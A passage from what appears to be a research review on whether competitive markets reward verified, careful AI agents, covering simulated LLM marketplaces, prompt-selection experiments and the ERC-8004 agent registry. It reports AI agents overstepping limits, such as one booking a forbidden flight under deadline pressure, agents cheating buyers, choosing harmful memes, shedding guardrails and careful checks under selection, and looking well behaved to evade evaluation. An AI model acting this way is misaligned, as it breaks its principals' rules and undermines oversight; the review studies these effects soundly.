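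The sellers did not follow the incentives created by their markups either. Those with equal markups gained nothing from undertreating, but many still intended to do it. Buyers were right not to trust these sellers, but those who avoided them apparently did so because of the price. Both sides had correctly answered questions about the rules beforehand, so they seem to have understood how the market worked without considering how its prices would affect sellers' behaviour.

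### Whether repetition and reputation help

Erlei and Meub also let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets in each condition. Sellers cut their prices in the early rounds, and most buyers then entered. In half the conditions, buyers could recognise a seller they had used before, so each seller could build a private reputation with each buyer. Erlei and Meub measured efficiency as the share of possible gains from trade that the market achieved, where zero means it did no better than if everyone had stayed out.

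| Seller's instructions | No reputation, not verifiable | No reputation, verifiable | Reputation, not verifiable | Reputation, verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 9% | 78% | 50% |
| Maximise own payoff | 50% | 20% | 19% | 35% |
| Care only about fairness | 89% | 75% | 85% | 83% |
| Maximise joint payoff | 87% | 95% | 85% | 84% |

Verifiability appears to cut efficiency from 47 to 9 per cent when sellers have no instructions and buyers cannot recognise them. Reputation reverses the effect for sellers who maximise their own payoff, with verifiability raising efficiency from 19 to 35 per cent, but not for sellers with no instructions. Among the people who played the same game in the 2011 experiment, verifiability raised efficiency with and without reputation.

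However, much of the pattern in the first two rows probably comes from which problems the buyers happened to have. Sellers who always deliver the basic service fix only minor problems. If half of all problems are minor, such a market should bring in at most about 12 a round. The market behind the 47 per cent figure brought in 14.6, even though its sellers undertreated 99.8 per cent of serious problems and nearly a quarter of buyers stayed out. The reported incomes imply that about 63 per cent of the problems treated there were minor, compared with 40 per cent in the verifiable market.

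If half of the problems had been minor in both markets, the same behaviour would have given an efficiency of about 25 per cent without verifiability and 31 per cent with it. For sellers who maximise their own payoff, the same correction gives 21 per cent without verifiability and 30 per cent with it when there is no reputation system, and 25 and 32 per cent when there is one. The reversal disappears, and verifiability helps a little with or without reputation because more buyers take part. For sellers with no instructions and a reputation to protect, the corrected efficiency is 36 per cent without verifiability and 32 per cent with it.

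The finding about honesty does not depend on this correction. In the verifiable markets, sellers with no instructions and those who maximised their own payoff still undertreated between 97 and 100 per cent of serious problems. Reputation made little difference because buyers did not use it to punish sellers. When sellers maximised their own payoff and the service was not verifiable, buyers who could recognise them earned 0.87 a round. This was about half what they would have made by staying out of the market, but most kept buying.

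Verifiability also changed how much each type of seller earned. Without reputation, sellers with no instructions earned 2.04 a round when they could overcharge and 0.69 when they couldn't. The mix of problems cannot explain the drop, because a seller's profit does not depend on whether the problem gets fixed. Such a seller would have no financial reason to make its service verifiable. Sellers who cared about fairness went from roughly breaking even to earning 0.85, and those who maximised the joint payoff went from losing 0.82 to earning 0.31. Both groups also earned more under verifiability when buyers could recognise them.

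This fits the idea that verification suits honest sellers, but the experiments do not show that honest sellers would choose it or win customers with it. Verifiability applies to the whole market, so verifiable sellers never compete with unverifiable ones. Verification is also free in the experiments. A fair seller gains about 0.86 a round from it, so the seller would be better off without verification if it cost more than that.

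### Sellers who stake money on a claim

Liability worked in the one-shot markets because it protected buyers whether or not they understood the sellers' incentives. The warrants that Lei and colleagues tested offer similar protection, but each seller decides whether to attach one. In their simulation, GPT-4o plays ten sellers and ten buyers, who trade for ten rounds. Each condition was run five times. A high-quality product costs 4 to make, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4.

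A seller that passes off a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns 6, compared with 4 for selling a real high-quality product, and the buyer loses 4. If the seller has attached a warrant, the buyer can pay 1 to challenge it and collect the seller's deposit of 8, leaving the seller with a loss of 2. Cheating with a warrant therefore earns less on average than selling real high-quality products once buyers challenge more than a quarter of the fakes.

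Lei and colleagues compared a market that had only ratings with one that had ratings and warrants:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Total seller profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Profit from honest sales | 959 | 1,541 |
| Profit from fakes | 275 | 84 |
| Total buyer gain | 776 | 1,485 |
| Fakes sold | 46 | 14 |
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216 | 365 |

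Sales of fakes fell by more than two-thirds. Buyers' gains nearly doubled, and sellers as a group earned more because they made more of the products worth much more than they cost. Ten sellers who made only honest high-quality goods would have earned 1,600 in total, so the market with warrants came close to working as its designers hoped.

It is less clear why. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer in every run, whether or not it had a warrant. A seller could therefore have left the warrant off, sold fakes and lost no sales. Lei and colleagues show that a seller interested only in profit would do this, spending its whole budget on fakes and earning 54 a round instead of 16. Yet only about 13 per cent of the products GPT-4o sellers sold were fakes, even when ratings were the only restraint.

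The deposit can explain why sellers did not put warrants on fakes, but not why they made fewer fakes. The instructions may have contributed to the drop. Sellers in the market with warrants read an explanation of the penalties for misleading claims, and their written reasoning shifted from repairing their ratings to product quality and truthful advertising.

The number of fakes in the ratings-only market also varied widely between experiments. Sellers listed about 132 per run in an experiment that questioned them about their intentions, and sold 46 in the comparison with warrants. In a third set of runs, Lei and colleagues sent sellers a message about rising fees, a price war or a looming debt payment, and sales of fakes fell to between 7 and 10. Warrants reduced sales further, to zero after the message about fees and one after the message about debt, but only from about ten to eight after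 the message about a price war. The platform set all the prices, so no price war could take place. The message alone seems to have made warrants less effective, and they may also be less effective in markets where competitors really do cut prices.

### Fraud behind a visible rating

Karten and colleagues studied a market in which ratings are the buyers' main protection. Twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One fraudster controls three, six or nine of the seller accounts and advertises poor cars as better ones. Each round, a buyer sees up to five random listings, each with a price, a description and the seller's rating, and buys at most one car. When a fraudulent account's rating falls below 0.3, the fraudster replaces it with a new one rated 0.8.

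A poor car is worth $5,000 and a car in mint condition sells for at least $42,500, so a buyer can lose $37,500 on one bad purchase. When the fraudster ran three seller accounts, it took less than 5 per cent of sales revenue, whether the buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. When it ran nine, it took between 10 and 17 per cent. Its share of revenue was far below its share of the accounts, so the buyers were avoiding many of its listings. But they also bought less overall. Bids fell from about ten a round to six, partly because only three of the twelve sellers were honest.

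Honest sellers had nearly perfect ratings, while the fraudulent accounts' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Buyers saw these ratings but did not use them systematically. Karten and colleagues then gave buyers longer instructions that listed normal prices for each quality of car, warned that some sellers lie, and told them to weigh the description, the rating and their own past purchases. With six fraudulent accounts and Gemini buyers, this cut the fraudster's share of revenue by about 30 per cent. Buyers, who had been losing heavily, now almost broke even. Trade stayed at about the same level, so buyers did not protect themselves simply by refusing to buy.

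*Agent Bazaar* does not test any form of proof, and its results come from three runs per condition, but it does show where proof might help. A new fraudulent account starts with a better rating than an old one because buyers know nothing about it. Proof that a seller had not operated under another name would remove that advantage, although it would not verify anything about the cars being sold.

In the simulated job market of Chiu and colleagues, newcomers start with the average reputation, so an honest newcomer could gain by proving its accuracy. Suppose half of the workers are right 92 per cent of the time and half 55 per cent, so the average is about 74 per cent. If employers accepted proof of 92 per cent accuracy in place of a track record, the scoring formula would let a newcomer charge 40 per cent more than an unproved newcomer and get the same score. A worker that had already earned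 a reputation of 92 per cent would gain nothing from the proof. Verification would therefore replace reputation mainly for sellers without one, and they would have less reason to pay for it as their records grew.

### Why the results differ

In Mittal's model, callers hardly make decisions. A formula increases a seller's earnings as callers become more confident that the seller is reliable. A credential increases that confidence automatically, so no caller can overlook it, misread it or choose a cheaper seller by mistake. Language models can do all of these things, and GPT-5.1 buyers often did. A market that works when everyone responds correctly to evidence can therefore fail when buyers don't act on equally good evidence.

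The evidence was also harder to use in Erlei's markets. Mittal's credential separates reliable sellers from unreliable ones, which is what a caller wants to know. With verifiability, a buyer can see which service it received, but it has to work out from the markups whether that will be the right one. Under liability, buyers don't need to reason this way, and every buyer entered the market. This suggests that language-model buyers respond better to a promise about the result than to a fact from which they could infer it. Most of today's proofs that take little compute, such as proof of which model ran, provide only such a fact.

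Newer models may reason better about incentives, and instructions may help in the meantime, as they did for the car buyers. Human buyers in Erlei's experiments did favour AI sellers with better objectives once he disclosed those objectives. With the figures used earlier for Mittal's model, good agents keep buying a credential as long as at least about 27 per cent of callers act on it. None of these experiments measured whether language-model callers would reach that level, but a researcher could test this by replacing the formula in Mittal's market with language-model callers.

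The simulations also leave out most of what makes verification hard to sell. Mittal's credential costs an honest seller almost nothing, verifiability is free in Erlei's markets, and an honest seller in Lei and colleagues' market gets its deposit back. None of them tests a verified seller that has to charge more than its rivals. GPT-5.1 buyers tended to choose the same few low-priced sellers. Sellers with at least one customer served between 2.5 and 4 of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.6 in the human experiment. A verified seller that added even a small k to its price could lose nearly all of its customers in a market with buyers like these.

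## What does competition select for when careful work costs more?

Pilgrim and colleagues built a market in which careful work costs more and unprofitable agents go out of business. The agents provide no proofs and buyers cannot verify anything, so the experiment tests careful work, not verification. It is relevant to verifiable agents because producing a proof is also extra work that raises an agent's costs.

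### A market that removes unprofitable agents

Each run has 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differ only in their system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent gets the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents' only tool submits the answer, so they have to write out any working as text.

An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance falls below zero, it goes bankrupt. The program then picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random, has Claude write a variation of that agent's prompt, and gives it to a replacement agent.

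One market fines an agent 500 for each wrong answer and charges nothing for tokens. An agent gains 100 when it is right and loses 400 when it is wrong, so it must be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The first agents were right only 37 per cent of the time, and at that rate an agent loses an average of 215 a round.

The other market charges 1 unit per token written and nothing for errors. The first agents wrote about 309 tokens per answer, so they lost about 209 units a round. At that rate, an agent has 164 units left after four rounds and goes bankrupt in the fifth. To stay in business indefinitely, it has to answer in 100 tokens or fewer.

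Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with their neutral control, which had no payments and replaced agents at random:

| Condition | Right answers, first round | Right answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

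If the control rose because rewriting tends to make prompts more thorough, rather than by chance, the fines account for only about half of the improvement in the first market. The collapse in the second market is then more striking, because the token charge must have outweighed that tendency as well.

Agents that did well in the market that charged for errors would have failed in the one that charged for tokens, and vice versa. An agent that writes 443 tokens loses 343 a round when it pays for tokens, and an agent that is right 10 per cent of the time loses an average of 350 a round when it pays for errors. At those rates, either would go bankrupt in its third round.

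### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell in the second market, although no agent was paid to be wrong, because the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, and the steps use tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was about as strong in the control, so it comes from how the model works and not from the payments. Token use and accuracy are what biologists call correlated traits. They share a mechanism, so selection on one also changes the other.

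The surviving prompts in the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations", while those in the market that charged for tokens included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Double-checking uses tokens, so an agent that paid for tokens and earned nothing for accuracy would go bankrupt sooner if it double-checked.

The agents cut corners because the program copied prompts that had been profitable, not because they chose to. They never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts did not know the rule either. A developer who tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best profit margin could remove its checks in the same way, without deciding to. Training the agents to be honest might not prevent this, because no agent has to do anything dishonest.

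Charging for tokens also reduced variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, whereas in the market with fines an average of five founders still had descendants. If customers later began to care about accuracy, sellers who had been charged for tokens would have fewer different prompts to build on.

### When the lesson carries over to checking

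Suppose the agents in the contract market differ in how thoroughly they compare each summary with the original clause. Thorough comparison takes more computing, so it costs more. The firm pays per contract and cannot tell a checked summary from an unchecked one when it pays. Sellers copy whichever version makes the most money. If all this holds, checking will decline, even if everyone involved would prefer more of it.

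The $1.00 and $1.30 agents from the earlier market model show how fast this could happen. If buyers foresee none of the loss from failures, the verified agent seems 30 cents worse to them. Its market share falls from half to about 5 per cent after ten rounds, and the average loss from failures rises from 50 to 77 cents a task.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that choose their own tools. A guardrail slows down the tool it protects and sometimes blocks an unusual action, so the tool scores better without it. Unless the score includes safety, the agent keeps the tool and drops the guardrail. Over many such choices, an agent could remove every guardrail from its library without being attacked.

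The analogy fails if customers notice enough of the errors. Suppose a market charged agents for tokens and fined them for errors. The careful agents (443 tokens, 94 per cent right) would do better than the frugal ones (160 tokens, 10 per cent right) if the fine were more than about 337. With the original fine of 500, customers would have to catch about two-thirds of the errors. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market with both charges but have not run one.

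It also fails if careful work becomes cheap. With a calculator, the agents could have answered accurately in very few tokens, and a charge for tokens would have done little harm. Sellers in a real market can also set their own prices. Every agent in the experiment earned 100 per answer, so a careful one could not charge more, whereas the seller of the $12 contract review can ask customers to pay extra for careful work.

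A proof lets that seller show buyers part of its careful work. But competition would then favour sellers that can produce the proof cheaply. If buyers pay for a record that a comparison program ran, a seller can save money by running the weakest program that still produces the record. Nobody is paying for the quality of the comparison, so it may fall as accuracy did.

### Agents that drop safeguards under pressure

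An agent can also become less careful during a task, even without a market or copying. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave single agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one task, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The correct response was to refuse and explain why. After several searches, the agent decided that the urgency justified making an exception and booking a flight.

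All five models that Jiang and Tang tested without extra safeguards followed fewer rules under high pressure. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 71 to 55 per cent, while the share of tasks in which it met its goal rose from 61 to 69 per cent. A customer who looked only at results would have thought it had improved. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not help, and its compliance fell by 18 percentage points instead of 17.

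Goal success rose in only one other model, Llama-3-70B, and by just two points. It fell in the remaining three. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest drop in compliance, it fell by eight points. A market that paid only for finished tasks would therefore favour some, but not all, of the models that broke rules. All five models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

### How long good conduct lasts under selection

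*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when people copy agents that get rewarded and discard the rest. In each generation, many copies of one agent choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy in that generation. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the others produce none.

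If a share f of the copies does the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the long-run growth rate is

growth rate = log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Long-run growth is highest when f, the share of copies that do the task, equals p, the probability that the environment rewards the task. Suppose p is 80 per cent and each rewarded copy leaves two copies (m = 2). In ten generations, typically eight reward the task and two reward the rule. Over that period, a population grows almost sevenfold if 80 per cent of its copies do the task, but only 1.7-fold if 95 per cent do. If they all do, the population dies out in the first generation that rewards the rule. Selection can therefore preserve a careful minority, even though any single copy would be rewarded more often by always doing the task.

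This protection depends on all the copies facing the same risk. If each customer judged only its own copy, a population that always did the task would grow fastest and the careful minority would disappear. Contract review usually works this way, because one firm's complaint does not stop the seller from working for others. A scandal or ban that affected every copy of a model at once would be closer to a shared risk.

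Test environments can remove the careful minority before the agent reaches customers. If a test rewards only finished tasks, the population that always does the task grows fastest. If customers then reward following the rule in one generation out of five, the population that always does the task lasts five generations on average.

Brennan and colleagues also consider agents that learn from experience and start with no strong leaning either way. Suppose that people have rewarded such an agent 1,000 times for following a rule, and the agent then moves to an environment that rewards breaking it. Half of the copies break the rule only after 1,000 further rewards. But an observer who watches one copy on each occasion will probably see a first violation within 37 occasions, and by the same formula, one who watches 100 copies will probably see it within four. An agent that gives each new experience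 a weight of 10 per cent forgets faster. At least half of its copies break the rule after no more than seven occasions, however long it followed the rule before. These results describe simplified learners, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that deployed language models learn in the same way.

Someone also has to reward good conduct. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that rely on people to restore them after failures. Helping people uses a system's resources, so helpful systems survive competition only if people choose to restore them over unhelpful ones. Telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits of helpful AI, so people are tempted to leave the work to others. Users in *Trust or Check?* stopped monitoring for much the same reason.

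Inexpensive proofs could make it easier to identify the agents worth supporting. But Lo and Zhao warn that when people evaluate agents imperfectly, heavy penalties for bad conduct can make it more profitable to look well behaved, or to evade the evaluation, than to behave well.

### A market in which restraint paid

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament among ten language models in which restraint was the winning strategy. In each round, the models read about a viral event, chose a meme and an online community to post it in, and earned points for its popularity. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented a false claim as fact. The simulation removed 30 per cent of harmful posts and deducted points for them.

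The three models that chose harmful memes least often, about 22 per cent of the time, took the first three places. The two that chose them most often, around 90 per cent of the time, came last, and the first-placed model earned more than twice as much as the last. Sakib and colleagues then replaced the result of every harmful choice with the same model's average earnings from harmless jokes. With this change, nine of the ten models would have earned more.

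The payoffs explain much of this. A meme with a base score of b earns 6b in the community that suits it best, but a harmful one loses 4b if the simulation removes it. A harmful meme is therefore worth

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

on average, half as much as a harmless joke with the same base score. Harmful memes had somewhat higher base scores, but the best one available was still worth less than the best harmless joke in all 98 events. This market fined harm, much as the first of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets fined errors, so its result does not show that restraint pays where nobody penalises harm.

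The ranking also comes from a single tournament, and the top three included some of the strongest models, which may have been better at the game for other reasons. Mistral Large chose harmful memes half the time and still came fourth, ahead of two models that chose them 29 per cent of the time. Comparing each model's harmful choices with its own harmless ones gives better evidence, because it does not depend on differences in capability between models.

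The payoffs did not determine how often the models made losing choices. On average, they chose harmful memes 46 per cent of the time, although their instructions included a warning about removal. In separate tests of one model at a time, Sakib and colleagues set a higher target, described a run of losses, and threatened to eliminate a model that fell too far behind. All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 15 percentage points. A further experiment found that the elimination rule caused most of this increase. Raising the chance of removal from 30 to 50 per cent did not reduce harmful choices.

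Sakib and colleagues also report that models chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent after a round without one. This is weaker evidence that penalties fail to deter, because models that often choose harmful memes have more posts removed and so account for more of the rounds that follow a removal.

Competition could still have improved this market even if no model learned anything. The tournament did not replace losing models, but filling the market with copies of the five top earners would have cut the rate of harmful memes from 46 to 29 per cent, the average for those five. By contrast, when the market charged only for tokens, copying successful agents removed careful work.

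### Whether small overheads are fatal

The careful agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment used nearly three times as many tokens as the frugal ones. Verification can add much less overhead, since ten proofs at the cost Solberg measured would add about 5 per cent to the price of a $12 contract review. People disagree about whether even a small overhead is viable in a competitive market.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the time ChatGPT appeared, defines an alignment tax as any extra burden of making an AI system behave as intended. One form is lost performance, measured by the computing needed to make up for it. If a safer model always needs two attempts to match one from its rival, the tax is 100 per cent. The essay warns that even 10 per cent might be too much in a competitive market, because customers who access models through an API can switch easily.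 It points out that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and that more people adopted those two, but acknowledges that the products differed in other ways.

The same essay also describes a negative tax. People preferred the answers of a small version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) adds that training a model to follow instructions rules out most of the text it could produce, but what remains is much more useful, and that customers often give up some capability for reliability. It also argues that a small overhead is fatal only in a highly efficient market. It predicted that a few cautious companies would dominate AI and that their race would settle into a comfortable oligopoly, which would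 leave room for modest extra costs.

The prediction about competition has held up less well than the point about reliability. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. They found that the number of models and suppliers grew rapidly and that the leaders changed often.

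Even so, customers did not all switch to the cheapest model. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10 per cent price rise reduces usage by slightly more than 10 per cent. A seller that passed on a small verification cost would keep most of its business, at least at first. The estimate is preliminary and is little guide to the long run, when the damage would occur according to the first essay.

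Large price differences also persist. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter and cost six times as much as open ones on average. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that many users will pay more for quality, capability or stability, while hobbyists tend to choose cheaper models.

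*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes OpenRouter's customers as the most sensitive to price and capability, and notes that they do not include large companies with negotiated contracts. Those companies probably switch more slowly, so they may tolerate a larger overhead. But the usage figures do not separate what customers pay for reliability from what they pay for capability or a familiar brand, and they do not measure demand for proof.

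In the market model, a small overhead with no visible benefit reduces an agent's market share as much as a large one does, but more slowly. If verification costs 3 cents more per task and buyers see no advantage in it, a verified agent that starts with half the market still has 43 per cent after ten rounds, but only 5 per cent after 100. A slight benefit is enough to reverse this decline. For a buyer that bears the full $40 cost of a failure, a 3-cent proof covers its cost if it prevents one failure in about 1,300 tasks, although few buyers would notice so small a difference from their own experience.

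## Do real buyers choose verified agents?

Studies of real buyers, like the simulations, have to use substitutes for proof. The closest evidence about people comes from an experiment that used test scores, and the closest from a working market comes from ERC-8004, a public registry where clients rate agents. Its designers also planned a section for proofs, but that section had not opened when researchers studied the registry.

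### People choosing among AI systems

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each. Participants decided whether photographs of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loan applications and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins (about 10 US cents), and participants found out after every decision whether the answer was right.

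A good system was right 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. All the good systems scored about 90 per cent. Most of the poor ones scored about 65, but a third scored about 90, as a real model might if it did well on a benchmark and badly on new cases.

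The second and third columns below follow from this set-up, and the last two are results. The fourth column combines the groups with and without scores.

| Poor systems in ten | AI right, if chosen at random | AI right, if chosen from the high scorers | Decisions handed to AI | Extra coins per ten decisions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 24 |
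| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 8 (not statistically significant) |

Seeing the scores did not significantly change how often people used AI, but it helped them pick better systems when they did. With three poor systems, the gain of 36 coins amounts to about 1.2 more right answers in ten. The scores helped despite being incomplete because a low score always meant a poor system, so participants could avoid low scorers without working out any probabilities. With six poor systems, avoiding them was enough to make AI more likely to be right than a person's own judgement, which earlier studies suggested would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

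Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the scores less well when poor systems were common, but most of the problem seems to have been that the scores revealed too little. They report that participants chose a poor system 15 percentage points too often when six of the ten systems were poor, and 55 points too often when nine were. These gaps appear to be measured from the share of all ten systems that were poor but scored well, which was 20 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. Someone who sensibly picked at random from the high scorers would have got a poor system 33 and 75 per cent of the time, so participants did only about 2 and 10 points worse than that.

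Another 30 people faced nine poor systems and a good one, but also saw a score for the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one. They earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. Although the good system was right nine times in ten, they handed over just 58 per cent of their decisions, which cost them an average of 147 coins each over the whole experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment did not distinguish between them.

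Experience did not substitute well for scores. People overestimated the number of poor systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates barely improved even with immediate feedback. A firm that learns only years later that a contract summary was bad would have even less feedback to judge agents by.

People will therefore favour a system with better evidence when the evidence is free and easy to read. The experiment does not show that they would pay for it, because every system cost the same and the scores were free. With three poor systems, the scores were worth 3.6 coins per decision, or 12 per cent of what a right answer earned. With six poor systems, they were worth 8 per cent. The results suggest that if verification had cost more than this, the average participant would have been better off without the scores.

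Erlei and colleagues also review studies of markets where buyers had more at stake. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades prominently, customers moved towards those with better grades, and hygiene improved. Public report cards on health care influenced patients' choices but also gave providers a reason to avoid high-risk patients. The seller of a contract agent could similarly improve the agent's published success rate by turning away difficult contracts.

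### What firms ask for

Firms report worries about agents, but the survey figures do not show that they pay more for verified ones. According to CryptoSlate, surveys by Dynatrace found that about half of agent projects had stalled at the pilot stage. Security and compliance were a problem for 52 per cent, and people still had to check about 70 per cent of AI decisions. Dynatrace has an interest in such results because it sells software for monitoring computer systems.

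The amount of human checking suggests what a proof might be worth. Suppose a lawyer's check costs $5 and the firm in the contract example checks 70 per cent of its summaries. Checking then costs an average of $3.50 a contract, compared with $2.50 for verification. The firm would save money if the proof made the lawyer's check unnecessary, but the signed record cannot show that a summary is right, so the firm would probably pay for both.

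The 2025 AI Agent Index found formal safety documents for only four of its 30 agents. This suggests that large customers were not refusing to buy without them, although some sellers may share theirs privately with customers. Purchase contracts would be better evidence if they showed whether the buyer required an attestation and how much more it paid for one.

### ERC-8004, a registry open to any agent

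ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent identifier and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The validation registry is meant for independent checks, and Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lists several types, including cryptographic proofs, secure hardware, and validators who re-run the work and stake money on the result.

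*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers the first two registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of adding a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
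| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Of the 173,473 registered agents, only about 12,000, or 7 per cent, had a valid file that listed a service. The study's abstract calls these services live, but the classification required only that the file list one. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no link to a file. Registration was cheap enough to do in bulk, and batch transactions created 48 per cent of Ethereum's agents. Some platforms registered thousands of identities and passed them to other people.

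Other studies found similar results. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that about 95 per cent of some 34,000 registered agents had no recorded client. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites work by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, who also found many registrations but little activity. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of uptake.

### Why the ratings carry little information

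Reviewers can enter any number as a rating and give it any label. Some enter a score, some enter true or false, and some enter the agent's revenue in dollars. Even ratings that share the label "review" mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. An average of these ratings therefore doesn't measure any single quality of the agent.

The ratings are also easy to fake. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get round this by opening a new account. Even if the registry capped every rating at 100, an owner could raise an agent's average to a chosen target with a number of perfect scores equal to

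existing ratings × (target − current average) ÷ (100 − target)

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four perfect scores to reach 90. The median agent needed only one. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, and the median agent had received 70 cents in payments, roughly 259 times the cost of a rating. In Mittal's terms, the cost of faking is far below the overclaim gain, so buyers cannot use a high rating to tell good agents from bad ones.

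*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts received their first funds from the same source. This could wrongly flag strangers who drew their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest flagged groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than honest reviewing. On Base, only 6 per cent of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind agents normally accept.

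A careful buyer would ignore such ratings even if it badly wanted reliable evidence, so their failure is better evidence about the registry's design than about demand for proof.

### The missing validation registry

The validation registry would give a better test of demand, but buyers could not use it on the three main networks during the study because it had not launched there. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a page from a blockchain services company, reports that in late April the registry ran only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestation.

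Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026) describes how the registry should work. Someone who wants an agent checked names a validator and the quality to test, such as safety or accuracy, and can link to a description of the test. The validator replies with a score from 0 to 100, which stays on the public record. Only the named validator can reply, and if it never does, the request stays open. The registry confirms who gave the score, but it cannot detect a validator that took a bribe or ran the wrong test. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, therefore proposes a standard way to use a network of independent validators instead of one.

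Low prices may also limit demand. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, studied payments on Base made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. Over 30 days, 16,892 buyers made 11.6 million payments to 84,314 sellers, but the average payment was only 5.5 cents. Adding a full cryptographic proof at the 6.4 cents Solberg measured would more than double that price.

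If a failure wastes only the 5.5 cents the buyer paid, a proof that cuts the failure rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent saves about 0.08 cents per purchase, so few buyers would want it unless it cost almost nothing. Some purchases are larger than this average, and an agent that trades on faulty data can lose much more than it paid for the data. Even so, costly proofs are unlikely to catch on in a market made up mostly of tiny payments.

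Jin, Wu and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings on 26 networks by August. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but only 2 per cent of the ratings, while Base had 10.5 per cent of the identities and 79 per cent of the ratings. The August counts for Ethereum and Base are lower than the May ones, which suggests that the two studies counted differently, so these totals can't be used to measure how fast the registry grew after May.

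### A privacy seal that attracted the wrong sites

Websites had a similar problem in the early 2000s, when visitors could not tell which sites would misuse their details. Many sites paid a company called TRUSTe for a privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare sites with and without the seal. SiteAdvisor downloaded sites' software to look for malicious programs and gave sites new email addresses to see whether spam followed. By this measure, 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

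Edelman blamed lax requirements. A dishonest site could get the seal about as easily as an honest one, and it had more to gain from looking safe. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter rules and did not show the same pattern. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times.

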